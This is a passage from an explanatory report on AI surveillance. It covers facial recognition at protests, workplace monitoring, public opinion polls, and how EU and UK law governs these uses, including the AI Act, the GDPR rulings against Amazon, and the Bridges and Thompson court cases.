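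Some evidence for the first premise comes from a survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales, reported in the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025). When asked about a public area with live facial recognition, 67 per cent said it would not affect whether they went there. Another 17 per cent said they might avoid the area or spend less time there, 4 per cent would avoid it completely, and 8 per cent would be more willing to go. Ethnic minority respondents were more likely to say they would or might avoid the area.

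If people behaved as they said they would, a march of 10,000 would lose about 400 people, and another 1,700 might hesitate. But the question didn't mention a march, committed protesters may be harder to deter than the average person, and people are poor at predicting their own behaviour.

Interviews give more detail about how self-censorship works. In *"I started seeing shadows everywhere"*, Stevens, Fussey and colleagues (2023) interviewed people in Zimbabwe who had been targets of state surveillance. Interviewees described losing trust in those around them, and human rights workers found it harder to organise. These are serious harms, but the interviews can't show what cameras alone would do, because the researchers sought out people with experience of surveillance and the state had used informers as well as digital monitoring.

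There is also evidence from online behaviour. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after the June 2013 revelations about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. This evidence doesn't rely on self-reports, but reading an article at home is very different from joining a march.

The most relevant statistics on protest come from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined nearly 3 million government purchase contracts with 9,267 reports of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, and found that local police and security agencies bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. It is hard to measure what the purchases achieved, because the places that bought the most often had the most unrest.

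Beraja and colleagues therefore used local weather, which the police can't control. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, conditions such as rain and thunder affect whether it also breaks out in a particular area. The researchers tested whether weather that favours unrest had less effect where the police had already bought more facial recognition.

Protest-prone weather was associated with a smaller rise in unrest where the police had more AI. In an area with an average amount of police AI, a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) in protest-prone weather was associated with a rise in unrest of about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the police had one standard deviation more AI, the rise in unrest was about 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter smaller. Facial recognition companies' contracts with other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect,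 which makes it less likely that the result only reflects better-run local governments buying more technology.

The result is suggestive, but I would not call the quarter a precise figure.

Two of the four versions of the estimate are statistically significant only at the weaker 10 per cent level. The technology wasn't assigned at random, so places that bought more of it may also have cracked down in other ways, although accounting for police hiring barely changed the result. The unrest data come from news reports in a country that censors news. Only about a quarter of the events were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott. The study also can't tell whether people stayed at home out of fear or the police found the organisers first.

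Defenders of British policing can fairly reply that a protester in London faces far less risk than one in China or Zimbabwe. Police may also need to find a violent suspect in a crowd. But whether surveillance deters people from protesting depends on what they fear the police might do later, and footage may outlast several governments. Banning live facial recognition at peaceful protests would remove much of that fear, and police would lose little because they mostly use it at crime hotspots.

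### Who carries the burden?

Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, objected after figures showed that more than half of a year's deployments took place in areas with a higher proportion of Black residents. She asked why someone should face more surveillance simply because they shop on Deptford High Street. She argues that scanning burdens innocent people, and that police treat some communities as more criminal by scanning them much more than others.

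The risk of a false alert also rises with repeated scanning. Suppose the cameras produce one false alert per 10,000 passes. Someone who passes them 100 times a year has about a 1 per cent chance of a false alert, compared with 0.01 per cent for someone who passes once. The risk is higher still for people in groups that the software misidentifies more often.

The police reply that they use the cameras where crime is concentrated and catch serious offenders there. Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) reports around 2,500 arrests from the cameras since the start of 2024, including arrests of people suspected of violent and sexual offences. People who live near a crime hotspot are also more likely to be victims, so they stand to gain most if the cameras work. Spreading the cameras evenly across London would mean scanning many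 more people in quiet areas for little benefit.

That is a good reason for an unequal distribution, but it depends on a reduction in crime that nobody has properly measured. Crime records also partly reflect where the police already look. But many of the people concerned support the technology. In a survey for the mayor in late 2022, published on the London Datastore, 80 to 82 per cent of respondents supported it, depending on the purpose, and support among Black Londoners was only one to five points lower. Majority support is relevant, though it doesn't make up for the harm to people whom officers wrongly stop.

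Low-paid workers face a similar inequality. Warehouse staff may have to account for every gap between scans, while their managers rarely have to account for their time. This is partly because repetitive work is easier to measure, but bargaining power also matters. Meta's engineers won a pause button within weeks of their protests, which few warehouse workers could expect.

### Uses that widen

There are good reasons to expect surveillance to expand beyond its first justification, though Stanley's claim that it always does is too strong. Once an operator has paid for cameras, adding another use costs little. Each new use is also only a small step to justify, and the operator often decides for itself whether to take it. The Holyhead ferry port, where a time-limited trial became a standing policy with more targets, fits this pattern.

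*Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* describes how the bank Barclays introduced software that gave managers anonymised data on how long employees spent at their desks, then extended it to track individuals. Employees who had accepted the first version because the data was anonymous would have had reason to feel cheated.

Defenders can reply that using surveillance for new purposes is sometimes good. If a shop's camera happens to film a murderer, it would be absurd to withhold the footage because the owner bought the camera to catch shoplifters. So a new purpose isn't automatically wrong, but that doesn't mean the operator should be the one to approve it.

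The law can also reverse an expansion. England and Wales used to keep DNA profiles from many people who had been arrested but not convicted. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against this in 2008, Parliament changed the law, and the authorities deleted more than a million profiles. But this took years, and Statewatch points out that the police's searchable photographs still include many people who were never charged. Requiring fresh approval before each new use would be better than relying on a court to undo it afterwards.

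### Power at work

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Private Government* (2017) that employers often govern their workers with little accountability to them. Monitoring strengthens that power. Many workers can't freely refuse monitoring, and they learn little about how their employer uses the extensive data it collects about them. Even a well-meaning employer then holds information it could use against someone who complains or joins a union.

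H&M managers in Nuremberg, Germany, kept notes on employees' health and family problems. The notes came to light when the files accidentally became visible on a company network, and a German regulator fined the retailer about €35 million.

Employers have a strong answer to these objections when they must protect data, assets or safety. A bank can't let its staff opt out of security logs, because a thief could then avoid being recorded. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* cites an estimate that 15 per cent of departing employees took sensitive intellectual property with them. The estimate may be high, because it comes from DTEX, which sells software to prevent such theft, but the theft does happen. The paper also warns that excessive monitoring can produce so many alerts that security staff miss the important ones. Employers therefore have their own reason to monitor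 narrowly, and their need for security logs doesn't justify recording details of employees' private lives, such as a divorce.

Another defence is the long-standing hope that software will be less arbitrary than a supervisor. Software also leaves a record that a worker could use to challenge a decision. This defence holds when the software's rule measures the job well and workers can see their own records. Otherwise, the software is consistently unfair. Even with a good rule, the employer keeps its power because it still chooses the rule.

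### How the question changes the answer

Opinion polls seem to contradict each other because their questions differ. The Star's *Britons say they oppose police use of facial recognition tech* (2019) reports a poll about police using "artificial intelligence such as facial recognition technology". *A safer city through technology?* (2026), from the Police Foundation, a British policing think tank, describes a survey of over 1,000 Londoners about AI in general and then about particular uses. The University of Reading article separates comfort with the technology from trust in the police.

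| Survey | What people considered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poll reported by The Star, 2019 | Police using AI such as facial recognition to identify suspects | Almost two in three disagreed |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, 2019, cited by the Home Office | Facial recognition in criminal investigations | About 70% supported it |
| Home Office, January 2025 | Facial recognition in policing | 64% supported it, 11% opposed it |
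| University of Reading, January 2026 | Searching for people on police watchlists | Almost 80% were comfortable |
| University of Reading, January 2026 | Whether police will use the technology responsibly | About 55% trusted them |
| The Police Foundation, June 2026, London | Police using AI "generally" | 33% supported it, 40% opposed it |
| The Police Foundation, June 2026, London | Specific uses, such as linking crimes | At least 60% supported almost every one |

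The two results from 2019 conflict, and the wording probably explains much of the gap. "Artificial intelligence" suggests a machine making decisions, while "criminal investigations" reminds people of a benefit. Support also depends on purpose and place. In the Home Office survey, 81 per cent accepted live facial recognition at airports and 61 per cent on high streets, but only 37 per cent on residential streets. At protests, 64 per cent accepted it, so Liberty's position on protests is probably a minority one. It could still be right, since rights to protest exist partly to protect unpopular minorities.

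Of the 306 people who said police should never use live facial recognition to find suspects, 54 per cent accepted it for murder when they saw a list of offences. Supporters also set conditions, and only 24 per cent of all respondents thought it was always acceptable. The Home Office's description of live facial recognition said that an officer reviews each match, but it gave no error rates and didn't say how few alerts concern murder. A Computer Weekly article describes a more obvious case of one-sided description, in which a police officer emailed residents about a planned deployment, listed only benefits, and asked whether they would support it.

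Support may also be falling. The London Datastore reports that 77 per cent of Londoners backed live facial recognition to identify violent criminals in the year to June 2026, seven points fewer than a year earlier. The University of Reading researchers found that trust in the police to use it responsibly had fallen from 63 per cent in 2020, while comfort had barely changed. (The 2020 survey covered the whole UK and the later one only England and Wales.)

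Companies pay for some of these polls, including one of 2,000 British adults commissioned by Face Int, which sells facial verification. According to GB News' *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught*, 57 per cent saw live facial recognition as a step towards a surveillance state, while 54 per cent agreed that innocent people shouldn't worry about it. At least 11 per cent must therefore have agreed with both. Most people seem to want the police to catch dangerous offenders and to have firm limits on how they do it, which is compatible with several laws.

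### Ban it or regulate it?

Statewatch and Big Brother Watch want to prohibit live facial recognition. JUSTICE (2026), a British law reform group, would allow it only to prevent or detect serious harm, and only with reasonable suspicion tied to the particular deployment and prior approval from an independent body. Liberty says it is legitimate to hold that police should never use the technology, but seeks safeguards because the government is committed to it.

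*Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (Gikay, 2026) argues against banning facial recognition. Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University of London, wants rules that become stricter as the risk rises, with independent approval for some deployments. He compares today's campaigners with those who opposed ordinary CCTV, which is now widely accepted, and says a ban would have prevented police from learning to use facial recognition safely. The government also favours regulation, but is keener to expand the use of facial recognition. Jones (2025), in *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement*, said as policing minister that she wanted a legal framework that would enable use at "significantly greater scale".

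The comparison with CCTV is weaker than it looks, because people accepted CCTV when most of the footage went unwatched. Gikay is right that a ban prevents some research, but allowing use doesn't guarantee that the research will be done. The University of Birmingham reports that police trials between 2016 and 2020 did not show clear benefits. A law could make continued use depend on a controlled trial.

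Part of the disagreement is about facts. Gikay thinks an independent regulator can keep the technology within limits, while Statewatch thinks no legal framework can prevent abuse. They also disagree about how much the arrests achieve. Some people on each side could move closer together with better evidence, such as whether crime falls, whether people avoid protests, and whether regulators refuse requests.

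The moral disagreement would remain even if a facial recognition system never misidentified anyone, immediately deleted the faces of everyone it wasn't looking for, and demonstrably prevented robberies. Gikay would presumably allow such a system. JUSTICE might, if the harm was serious enough and an independent body approved. Statewatch would still object, because it considers facial recognition in itself a disproportionate interference with people's rights, and Big Brother Watch says the same of indiscriminate mass surveillance. For both groups, lower crime doesn't justify scanning people who aren't suspected of anything.

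That absolute position is hard to reconcile with airport searches, unless airports are different because passengers choose to fly. But someone who thinks scanning could be justified in principle may still want to ban it if she expects the safeguards to erode. The two camps can cooperate in practice. According to Computer Weekly, Big Brother Watch, Liberty and JUSTICE were among 12 groups that signed a joint statement on the minimum protections a new law should contain.

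## What does European Union law forbid and require?

European Union law bans a few uses of AI surveillance and sets conditions for most of the rest. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, covers nearly every organisation that handles information about identifiable people, whether or not it uses AI. The AI Act of 2024 adds rules for particular kinds of AI system. When police investigate crime, they follow a separate data protection directive, which lets them process biometric data only when strictly necessary.

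### How the GDPR applies to surveillance

An organisation needs a legal basis to process personal data. Shops and employers usually rely on "legitimate interests" instead of consent, because people can seldom refuse surveillance freely. They must have a real interest, such as preventing theft, and must need the data to pursue it. Even then, the rights of the people they record may outweigh that interest.

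Public authorities can't use this basis for their official tasks and generally need a law that authorises the surveillance. In a case that later reached the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, the country's data protection regulator found that existing law did not allow the use of an algorithm to detect intrusions at school entrances. France passed a special law for its Olympic camera trial for much the same reason.

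Biometric data gets stronger protection under Article 9 of the GDPR, which prohibits using it to identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A shop's interest in catching thieves is not one of the exceptions. In 2021 Spain's regulator fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million for using cameras that compared every customer's face with the faces of people courts had barred from its shops.

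An organisation must also write an impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Large-scale monitoring of a public place always requires one. The assessment describes the system, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and how the organisation will reduce them. The organisation has to consult the regulator only if a high risk remains, so a careless organisation can approve its own plan without outside review, at least until somebody complains.

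Article 22 of the GDPR limits decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, as dismissal clearly does. There are exceptions, for example when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually demand that a human reconsider it.

Having a manager approve the software's decisions may not be enough to avoid this rule. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam applied it to Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers, because human involvement in them was little more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to the insurance claims handler who got a low score for a day of hard work, if her manager nearly always follows the software's advice on whom to dismiss.

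### Amazon's scanners, before and after the appeal

The most detailed workplace test of these rules concerns Amazon's French warehouses. In December 2023 the French regulator, the CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million, mainly over data from its workers' handheld scanners. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) explains the regulator's objections to three indicators and to how long the company kept the data. The Conseil d'État ruled on Amazon's appeal on 23 December 2025.

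| | What Amazon did | CNIL | Conseil d'État |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Stow machine gun" | Flagged an item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one | Unlawful | Lawful |
| "Idle time" | Flagged a scanner that was inactive for ten minutes or more | Unlawful | Lawful |
| "Latency under ten minutes" | Flagged interruptions of one to ten minutes | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Retention | Kept all the data and indicators for 31 days | Excessive | Excessive |

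The CNIL accepted that Amazon needed fairly precise monitoring to run its warehouses. Amazon had explained that its systems let it move trained staff between tasks, for example from storing products to packing them when orders peak. But the CNIL thought supervisors already had enough real-time data for this. The extra indicators meant a worker might have to justify any interruption, however short.

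The Conseil d'État disagreed. According to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a digest of national court rulings that bear on EU law, it found that the indicators did not go beyond what Amazon's legitimate interests required and did not excessively harm workers' privacy, health or safety. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports the court's reasoning that the speed indicator was meant to catch storage mistakes and didn't force anyone to work at a particular pace, and that the idle-time indicator ignored short pauses and did not govern workers' legal breaks. The court also described the latency indicator more narrowly than the CNIL had, as covering only the minutes around scheduled breaks.

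The court's view is reasonable for each indicator taken separately. Ten minutes without a scan may mean that a conveyor has jammed, and a supervisor would want to know. The CNIL was more concerned with the combined effect, which it described as continuous pressure on several thousand people. The CNIL's view seems closer to how a worker would experience the system, since the same scanner produces all three measurements.

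Amazon lost on retention, because the court agreed that it had not shown why it needed every indicator for 31 days. The court set the fine at €15 million. The CNIL had suggested that weekly totals for each employee would be enough to plan work, assess people and train them. Shorter retention helps workers, because software can't add up a month of small lapses if the employer has deleted the details. Amazon did not contest some more basic failures, such as not properly informing temporary workers about the data collection until April 2020 and letting several people share one account for the video surveillance software.

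The ruling doesn't bind courts in other EU countries, so a German or Spanish court could still take the CNIL's view. The Court of Justice could have set a rule for the whole EU, but the Conseil d'État declined to refer the case to it.

### Private messages and a cardboard protester

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg belongs to the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and has 46 member countries, including the United Kingdom. The court applies the European Convention on Human Rights. Its rulings influence EU law because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights must protect the rights it shares with the Convention at least as well as the Convention does.

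Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian engineer, set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. In 2007 the company recorded his messages for nine days, found that he had also been writing to his brother and his fiancée, and dismissed him for breaking its ban on private use of its computers. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, and said that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". Bărbulescu knew about the ban, but apparently not that the company could read his messages.

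National courts should check whether the employer gave clear notice in advance, how much it read, what reason it had, whether a less intrusive method would have worked, and what happened to the worker as a result. Monitoring is not unlawful in general. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a supermarket's use of hidden cameras for ten days to find out which cashiers were stealing, because the suspicion was serious, the filming was brief, and few people saw the recordings.

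*Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) concerned Nikolay Glukhin, who rode the Moscow metro in August 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained protester. Police found pictures of him on the messaging app Telegram, apparently identified him with facial recognition, and arrested him in the metro a week later. He said they also used live facial recognition to make the arrest. A Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of his protest.

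The European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. It required detailed rules and strong safeguards for facial recognition, above all for live use, but did not rule out using the technology against serious crime. Russia had already left the Council of Europe, so the judgment did little for protesters in Moscow, but it is more useful to people challenging police cameras in current member states such as France and the United Kingdom.

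### What the AI Act bans

The AI Act's first bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Three of these bans matter most for surveillance.

Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, and schools and universities may not do this to students, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's introduction cites the doubtful science behind such systems. It also says that pain and fatigue are not emotions, so the ban does not cover a camera that detects a lorry driver falling asleep. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the exceptions are narrow, and an employer may not monitor everyone's stress levels in the name of health. The guidelines also extend the ban to job applicants.

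Nobody may build or expand a face recognition database by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or from camera footage. Clearview AI built its collection this way. The GDPR already prohibited much of this, and in 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Clearview €30.5 million. The company has no office in the EU and says the GDPR doesn't apply to it. Its case shows that either law has limited force against a firm that can operate from elsewhere.

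The ban on live facial recognition by police has several exceptions. The Act calls the practice "real-time remote biometric identification", which means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing them with a database as events happen. Police may not do this in publicly accessible places unless it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- finding particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people
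- preventing a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack
- locating a suspect or offender in one of 16 listed kinds of crime, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even for these purposes, police need a national law that permits the technology, and a country can choose not to pass one. The force must then assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. Each use needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority, which must set limits on the time, the area and the people concerned. In an emergency, police can start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the data and results. They may never make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based only on a match.

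These limits still allow wide use. A search for a long list of suspects in serious crimes might meet them if a judge authorised it, and the cameras would scan every passer-by to find those suspects.

### Duties for high-risk systems, and their delay

The AI Act allows many other surveillance systems but classes them as high-risk. In employment, these include AI that selects job applicants, influences promotion or dismissal, assigns tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits, or monitors and evaluates performance. High-risk biometric systems include remote identification and the uses of emotion recognition that are still legal. They do not include systems that only verify a person's claimed identity, such as a fingerprint reader.

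A company that develops such a system must manage its risks, use suitable data, and test it for accuracy and security. It must also write technical documentation, make the system keep logs, and design it so that people can oversee and override it. An employer that uses the system must assign that oversight to someone with the training and authority to do it, and keep the logs for at least six months. Before using the system, the employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives. A worker can ask for a clear explanation of how the AI contributed to a decision that seriously affected her.

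For remote identification, two competent people must normally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. Countries can exempt the police and border authorities if they consider this rule disproportionate, so it may not apply where a mistake would be most serious.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that Parliament endorsed the amendment on 16 June and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted it on 29 June. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

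Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* notes that the Commission presented the amendment as "targeted simplification". A practical argument for a delay was that the technical standards for compliance were running late. But workers must wait another 16 months for protections that many employers had already begun preparing for. Some will wait longer, because the Act largely exempts systems that are on the market before the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The bans and the GDPR still apply in the meantime.

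### Four cases

Suppose a call centre installs software that analyses its agents' voices and flags those who sound irritated. The AI Act bans this system because a voice counts as biometric data and irritation is an emotion. The ban doesn't apply if the software analyses only customers' voices, because customers aren't at work there. To limit the analysis to customers, the company would have to separate the two voices reliably, which is harder when people interrupt each other.

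The Commission's guidelines also accept emotion recognition for an employee's personal training, as long as the results don't reach the human resources department or affect the employee's job. The Act contains no such exception, and the guidelines aren't binding, so an employer who relies on them takes a risk.

A tool that reads only the text of an agent's emails and labels them "resentful" is probably legal. Under the guidelines, text isn't biometric data, and the ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data. The ban's wording doesn't mention biometric data, so a court could still disagree. If the tool also used the rhythm of her typing, it would be banned, because that rhythm is a physical behaviour. The distinction makes little sense from the worker's point of view, since software can misjudge her mood from an email as easily as from her voice, and she may lose the same bonus.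 The GDPR already applies to the text tool, and if an employer used it to evaluate her, it would probably count as high-risk from December 2027.

It would be illegal for police in Lyon to repeat the Croydon live camera deployment with the same list of more than 16,000 people. Missing a court date over shoplifting is not one of the 16 kinds of crime, and no court or independent authority would have approved the search. A camera that looks for one abducted child near the station where she was last seen could be legal if France passed the necessary law. The ban covers only law enforcement, so a shop with a live watchlist would be subject to the GDPR instead.

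If the police search yesterday's recording from the same camera for a burglar, the ban doesn't apply, because this isn't real-time identification. (Waiting a few minutes wouldn't avoid the ban, because the Act counts short delays as real time.) The search is instead high-risk, and the rules for such searches apply from December 2027. Police looking for a particular suspect will then need authorisation from a court or another authority within 48 hours, but not when they first try to identify someone whom the evidence links to a crime. Every search will need a connection to an offence, a threat or a missing person, but any offence will be enough, including shoplifting. Until these rules apply, the limits come mainly from national law and the police data directive.

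The difference between the last two cases is hard to justify by the worry that police can trace someone's movements, since searches of stored footage do that better than live cameras. The worry that police will suddenly stop people in the street justifies it better.

### Delivery apps and works councils

The EU has stricter rules for people who get work through an app, such as food couriers and taxi drivers. Under the Platform Work Directive of 2024, platforms may not process data about workers' emotional state, read their private conversations, collect data while they aren't working or offering to work, or use data to predict whether they will join a union. Only a human may suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform must normally reply within two weeks. Most of these rights also cover people who are genuinely self-employed, and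 the directive makes it easier for those who aren't to prove that they are employees.

A directive sets aims that each country must write into its own law, and the deadline for this one was 2 December 2026. Two days earlier, Human Rights Watch called on governments to adopt those laws urgently (*EU*, 2026). On the deadline, the Commission urged them to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). If a government misses the deadline, couriers are in a weak position because they generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company.

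Workers in ordinary jobs may have a works council, which employees elect to represent them. A German employer needs its council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor behaviour or performance, and if they can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. The council can therefore bargain for conditions, such as a promise not to use call recordings for discipline. EU law gives workers' representatives much less power. It requires larger employers to inform and consult them about major changes, but an employer can go ahead despite their objections.

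*Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) argues that telling workers about a system shortly before it is installed gives them no real influence. It cites an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consultation with workers improved job quality without losing the technology's productivity gains. The sample is very small, and German employers are used to works councils, but the result is evidence against the idea that consultation must slow a company down.

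### Parliament's request and the Quality Jobs Act

On 17 December 2025 the European Parliament voted by 451 to 45, with 153 abstentions, to ask the European Commission for a law on algorithmic management that would cover every worker. Parliament can't propose EU laws itself. Its resolution, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), notes that computer programs monitor the performance of 26.5 per cent of EU workers.

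The European Parliament wants to extend much of the Platform Work Directive to ordinary jobs. Under the proposals in its resolution, a human would always have to decide on hiring, dismissal, contract renewal, pay and discipline. Employers would have to explain in writing what their systems do and what data they collect, and consult workers before introducing any that affect their pay, evaluation or hours. Labour inspectors would check whether the systems endanger workers' health. Parliament also says that consent should never justify automated monitoring at work.

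Its list of prohibited data is very broad. The list covers emotional states however the employer infers them, so it would close the gap for text-only mood detection. But it also bans any processing of workers' biometric data. Read literally, that would outlaw a fingerprint lock on a laboratory that stores dangerous viruses, so a final law would probably need a security exception.

The Commission plans to cover the subject in a wider law, the Quality Jobs Act. It consulted unions and employers in two stages, and the second ended on 28 September 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (2026). The Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several separate laws. Aloisi and De Stefano wrote on 30 November that Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner in charge, hoped to have the proposal adopted in early December.

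The European Trade Union Confederation demands binding legislation that covers algorithmic management (ETUC, 2026). Employers' federations such as BusinessEurope have resisted new rules, arguing that existing law already addresses the risks and that more legislation would burden companies. Parliament accepted some of these concerns and asked the Commission to assess the effect on small businesses and avoid duplicating other laws.

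The unions are right that there is a gap. The GDPR mainly governs what an employer does with data, so a system can comply with it and still set unreasonable targets, as Aloisi and De Stefano point out. Amazon's fine, for example, survived the appeal because of how long the company kept its records, not how fast people had to work. The AI Act won't fill the whole gap either, because simple software that counts scans may not qualify as AI. Employers can fairly answer that nobody knows how well the Act's high-risk duties will work, since they haven't taken effect. But that is partly because the EU delayed them, and it would be odd to use the delay as a reason to make workers wait even longer.

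A proposal from the Commission would still need the agreement of Parliament and national governments. If it were a directive, countries would then have time to write it into their own laws. For the Platform Work Directive, the process took five years from the proposal to the deadline for national laws.

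## What rules is the United Kingdom making?

The United Kingdom left the EU before the AI Act existed, so the Act's bans don't apply to British police or employers. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR and is still a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. No Act of Parliament deals specifically with police facial recognition, but in November 2026 the government promised one for England and Wales.

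### The patchwork

Police get their general power to prevent and detect crime from the common law, the rules that judges have developed in past cases. This power lets an officer watch or film a street without specific permission from Parliament. By contrast, legislation sets out when police may take fingerprints and DNA without consent and how long they may keep the results.

Other laws limit how police can use the common-law power. The Data Protection Act 2018 generally allows them to process biometric data only when strictly necessary. The Human Rights Act 1998 requires any interference with privacy to have a clear legal basis and be proportionate, and the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to consider how their work affects people of different races and sexes. For live cameras, forces must also follow a national Surveillance Camera Code, College of Policing guidance and their own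 published policies, according to a minister's answer on Parallel Parliament.

The Home Office (2025) called this a "patchwork". A committee letter published by the UK Parliament quotes the policing minister, Sarah Jones, who found it "complicated, inflexible and difficult to understand". Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026) goes further and describes a "legal vacuum" in England and Wales. That is too strong, because the Court of Appeal has used these laws to rule against a police force. (Scotland's government says it will make sure that facial recognition is lawful before its police deploy it.)

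### Who and where: the Bridges case

South Wales Police used live facial recognition near Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, while he was shopping in Cardiff in December 2017 and again while he was protesting outside an arms fair there in March 2018. His legal challenge failed in the High Court, but he won on three of his five grounds in the Court of Appeal, in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020).

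On the most important ground, the court found that the force's rules gave officers too much discretion over who could go on a watchlist and where to put the cameras. The watchlist categories included people about whom the police wanted intelligence, which could mean almost anyone. Under the Convention, an interference with privacy must be "in accordance with the law", which means that accessible rules must let people foresee roughly when it could happen and must prevent arbitrary decisions. The force's data protection impact assessment was also defective, because the force had wrongly assumed that it wasn't infringing privacy rights.

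Bridges also won his argument that the force had not done enough to check the software for bias. The force had never established whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities, and the manufacturer kept details of the training data confidential. The court had no clear evidence of bias, but it held that the force had to take reasonable steps to find out. It also held that having an officer check each alert was not enough, since people misidentify faces too.

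The judges rejected his argument that the scanning was disproportionate. They considered the effect on him negligible, and said that a negligible effect doesn't count for more because thousands of other people experience it too. This was a serious setback for campaigners, who mainly object to the number of innocent people scanned. It also meant that police could respond to the ruling by writing better policies and testing their software.

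### Thompson and Carlo against the Metropolitan Police

On 23 February 2024, cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, the volunteer who works against knife crime, with a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) records that officers questioned Thompson, asked him to prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints.

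Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the Metropolitan Police to court. They accepted that police may use live facial recognition in principle, but argued that the force's policy gave officers too much freedom to decide where, why and against whom to use it. If so, the force was interfering with people's privacy, free expression and freedom of assembly without a proper legal basis. Bridges had won his case with much the same argument.

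The High Court dismissed their claim on 21 April 2026. The policy allows live facial recognition only at hotspots for crime or missing people, in protective security operations such as those at major events, and at places where specific intelligence indicates someone on the watchlist is likely to be. It also has detailed criteria for watchlists. Senior officers must authorise each deployment after assessing whether it is proportionate, including whether it might deter lawful protest. The judges thought these rules together settled the two questions South Wales Police had left open.

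Thompson and Carlo objected that police could identify crime hotspots partly from "operational experience". The High Court interpreted this phrase as the force's collective knowledge, used alongside crime data, not one officer's hunch. The claimants also said that the policy allowed cameras across large parts of London, but the court answered that a broad power isn't necessarily arbitrary.

That answer is sound but limited. A rule that let police scan every street in London at noon would be clear, even though it would be very broad. Whether it went too far would be a question of proportionality, which the claimants did not raise. They also did not bring a claim under the equality duty, so the court never examined whether the force had done enough to check for bias. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions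 unanswered.

The judges also rejected the argument that live facial recognition had become materially more intrusive since Bridges. Little has changed for someone who isn't on the watchlist and sets off no alert. But South Wales Police typically used watchlists of 400 to 800 people at the time of Bridges, while London's now has more than 18,000 entries, and a larger watchlist raises the risk of a false alert.

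*R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) concerns a policy that the force adopted in September 2024, more than six months after officers stopped Thompson. It doesn't settle whether the rules that applied at the time of the stop were good enough. *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reported that the claimants' defeat was "set to be appealed".

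### What the government proposed in November 2026

The government is proposing new law despite the Metropolitan Police's victory. It had already begun a consultation, and it published its response on 4 November. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes specific powers and duties for police and other public bodies that use biometrics, facial recognition "and similar technologies". EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the law would cover law enforcement and certain safeguarding work.

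Councils that use watchlists for law enforcement should therefore come under the same law as the police. JUSTICE had asked for a similar scope, which would also include the tax and benefits authorities. Peters (2026) reports in *Councils call for more regulation amid facial recognition rollout* that councils themselves want more regulation.

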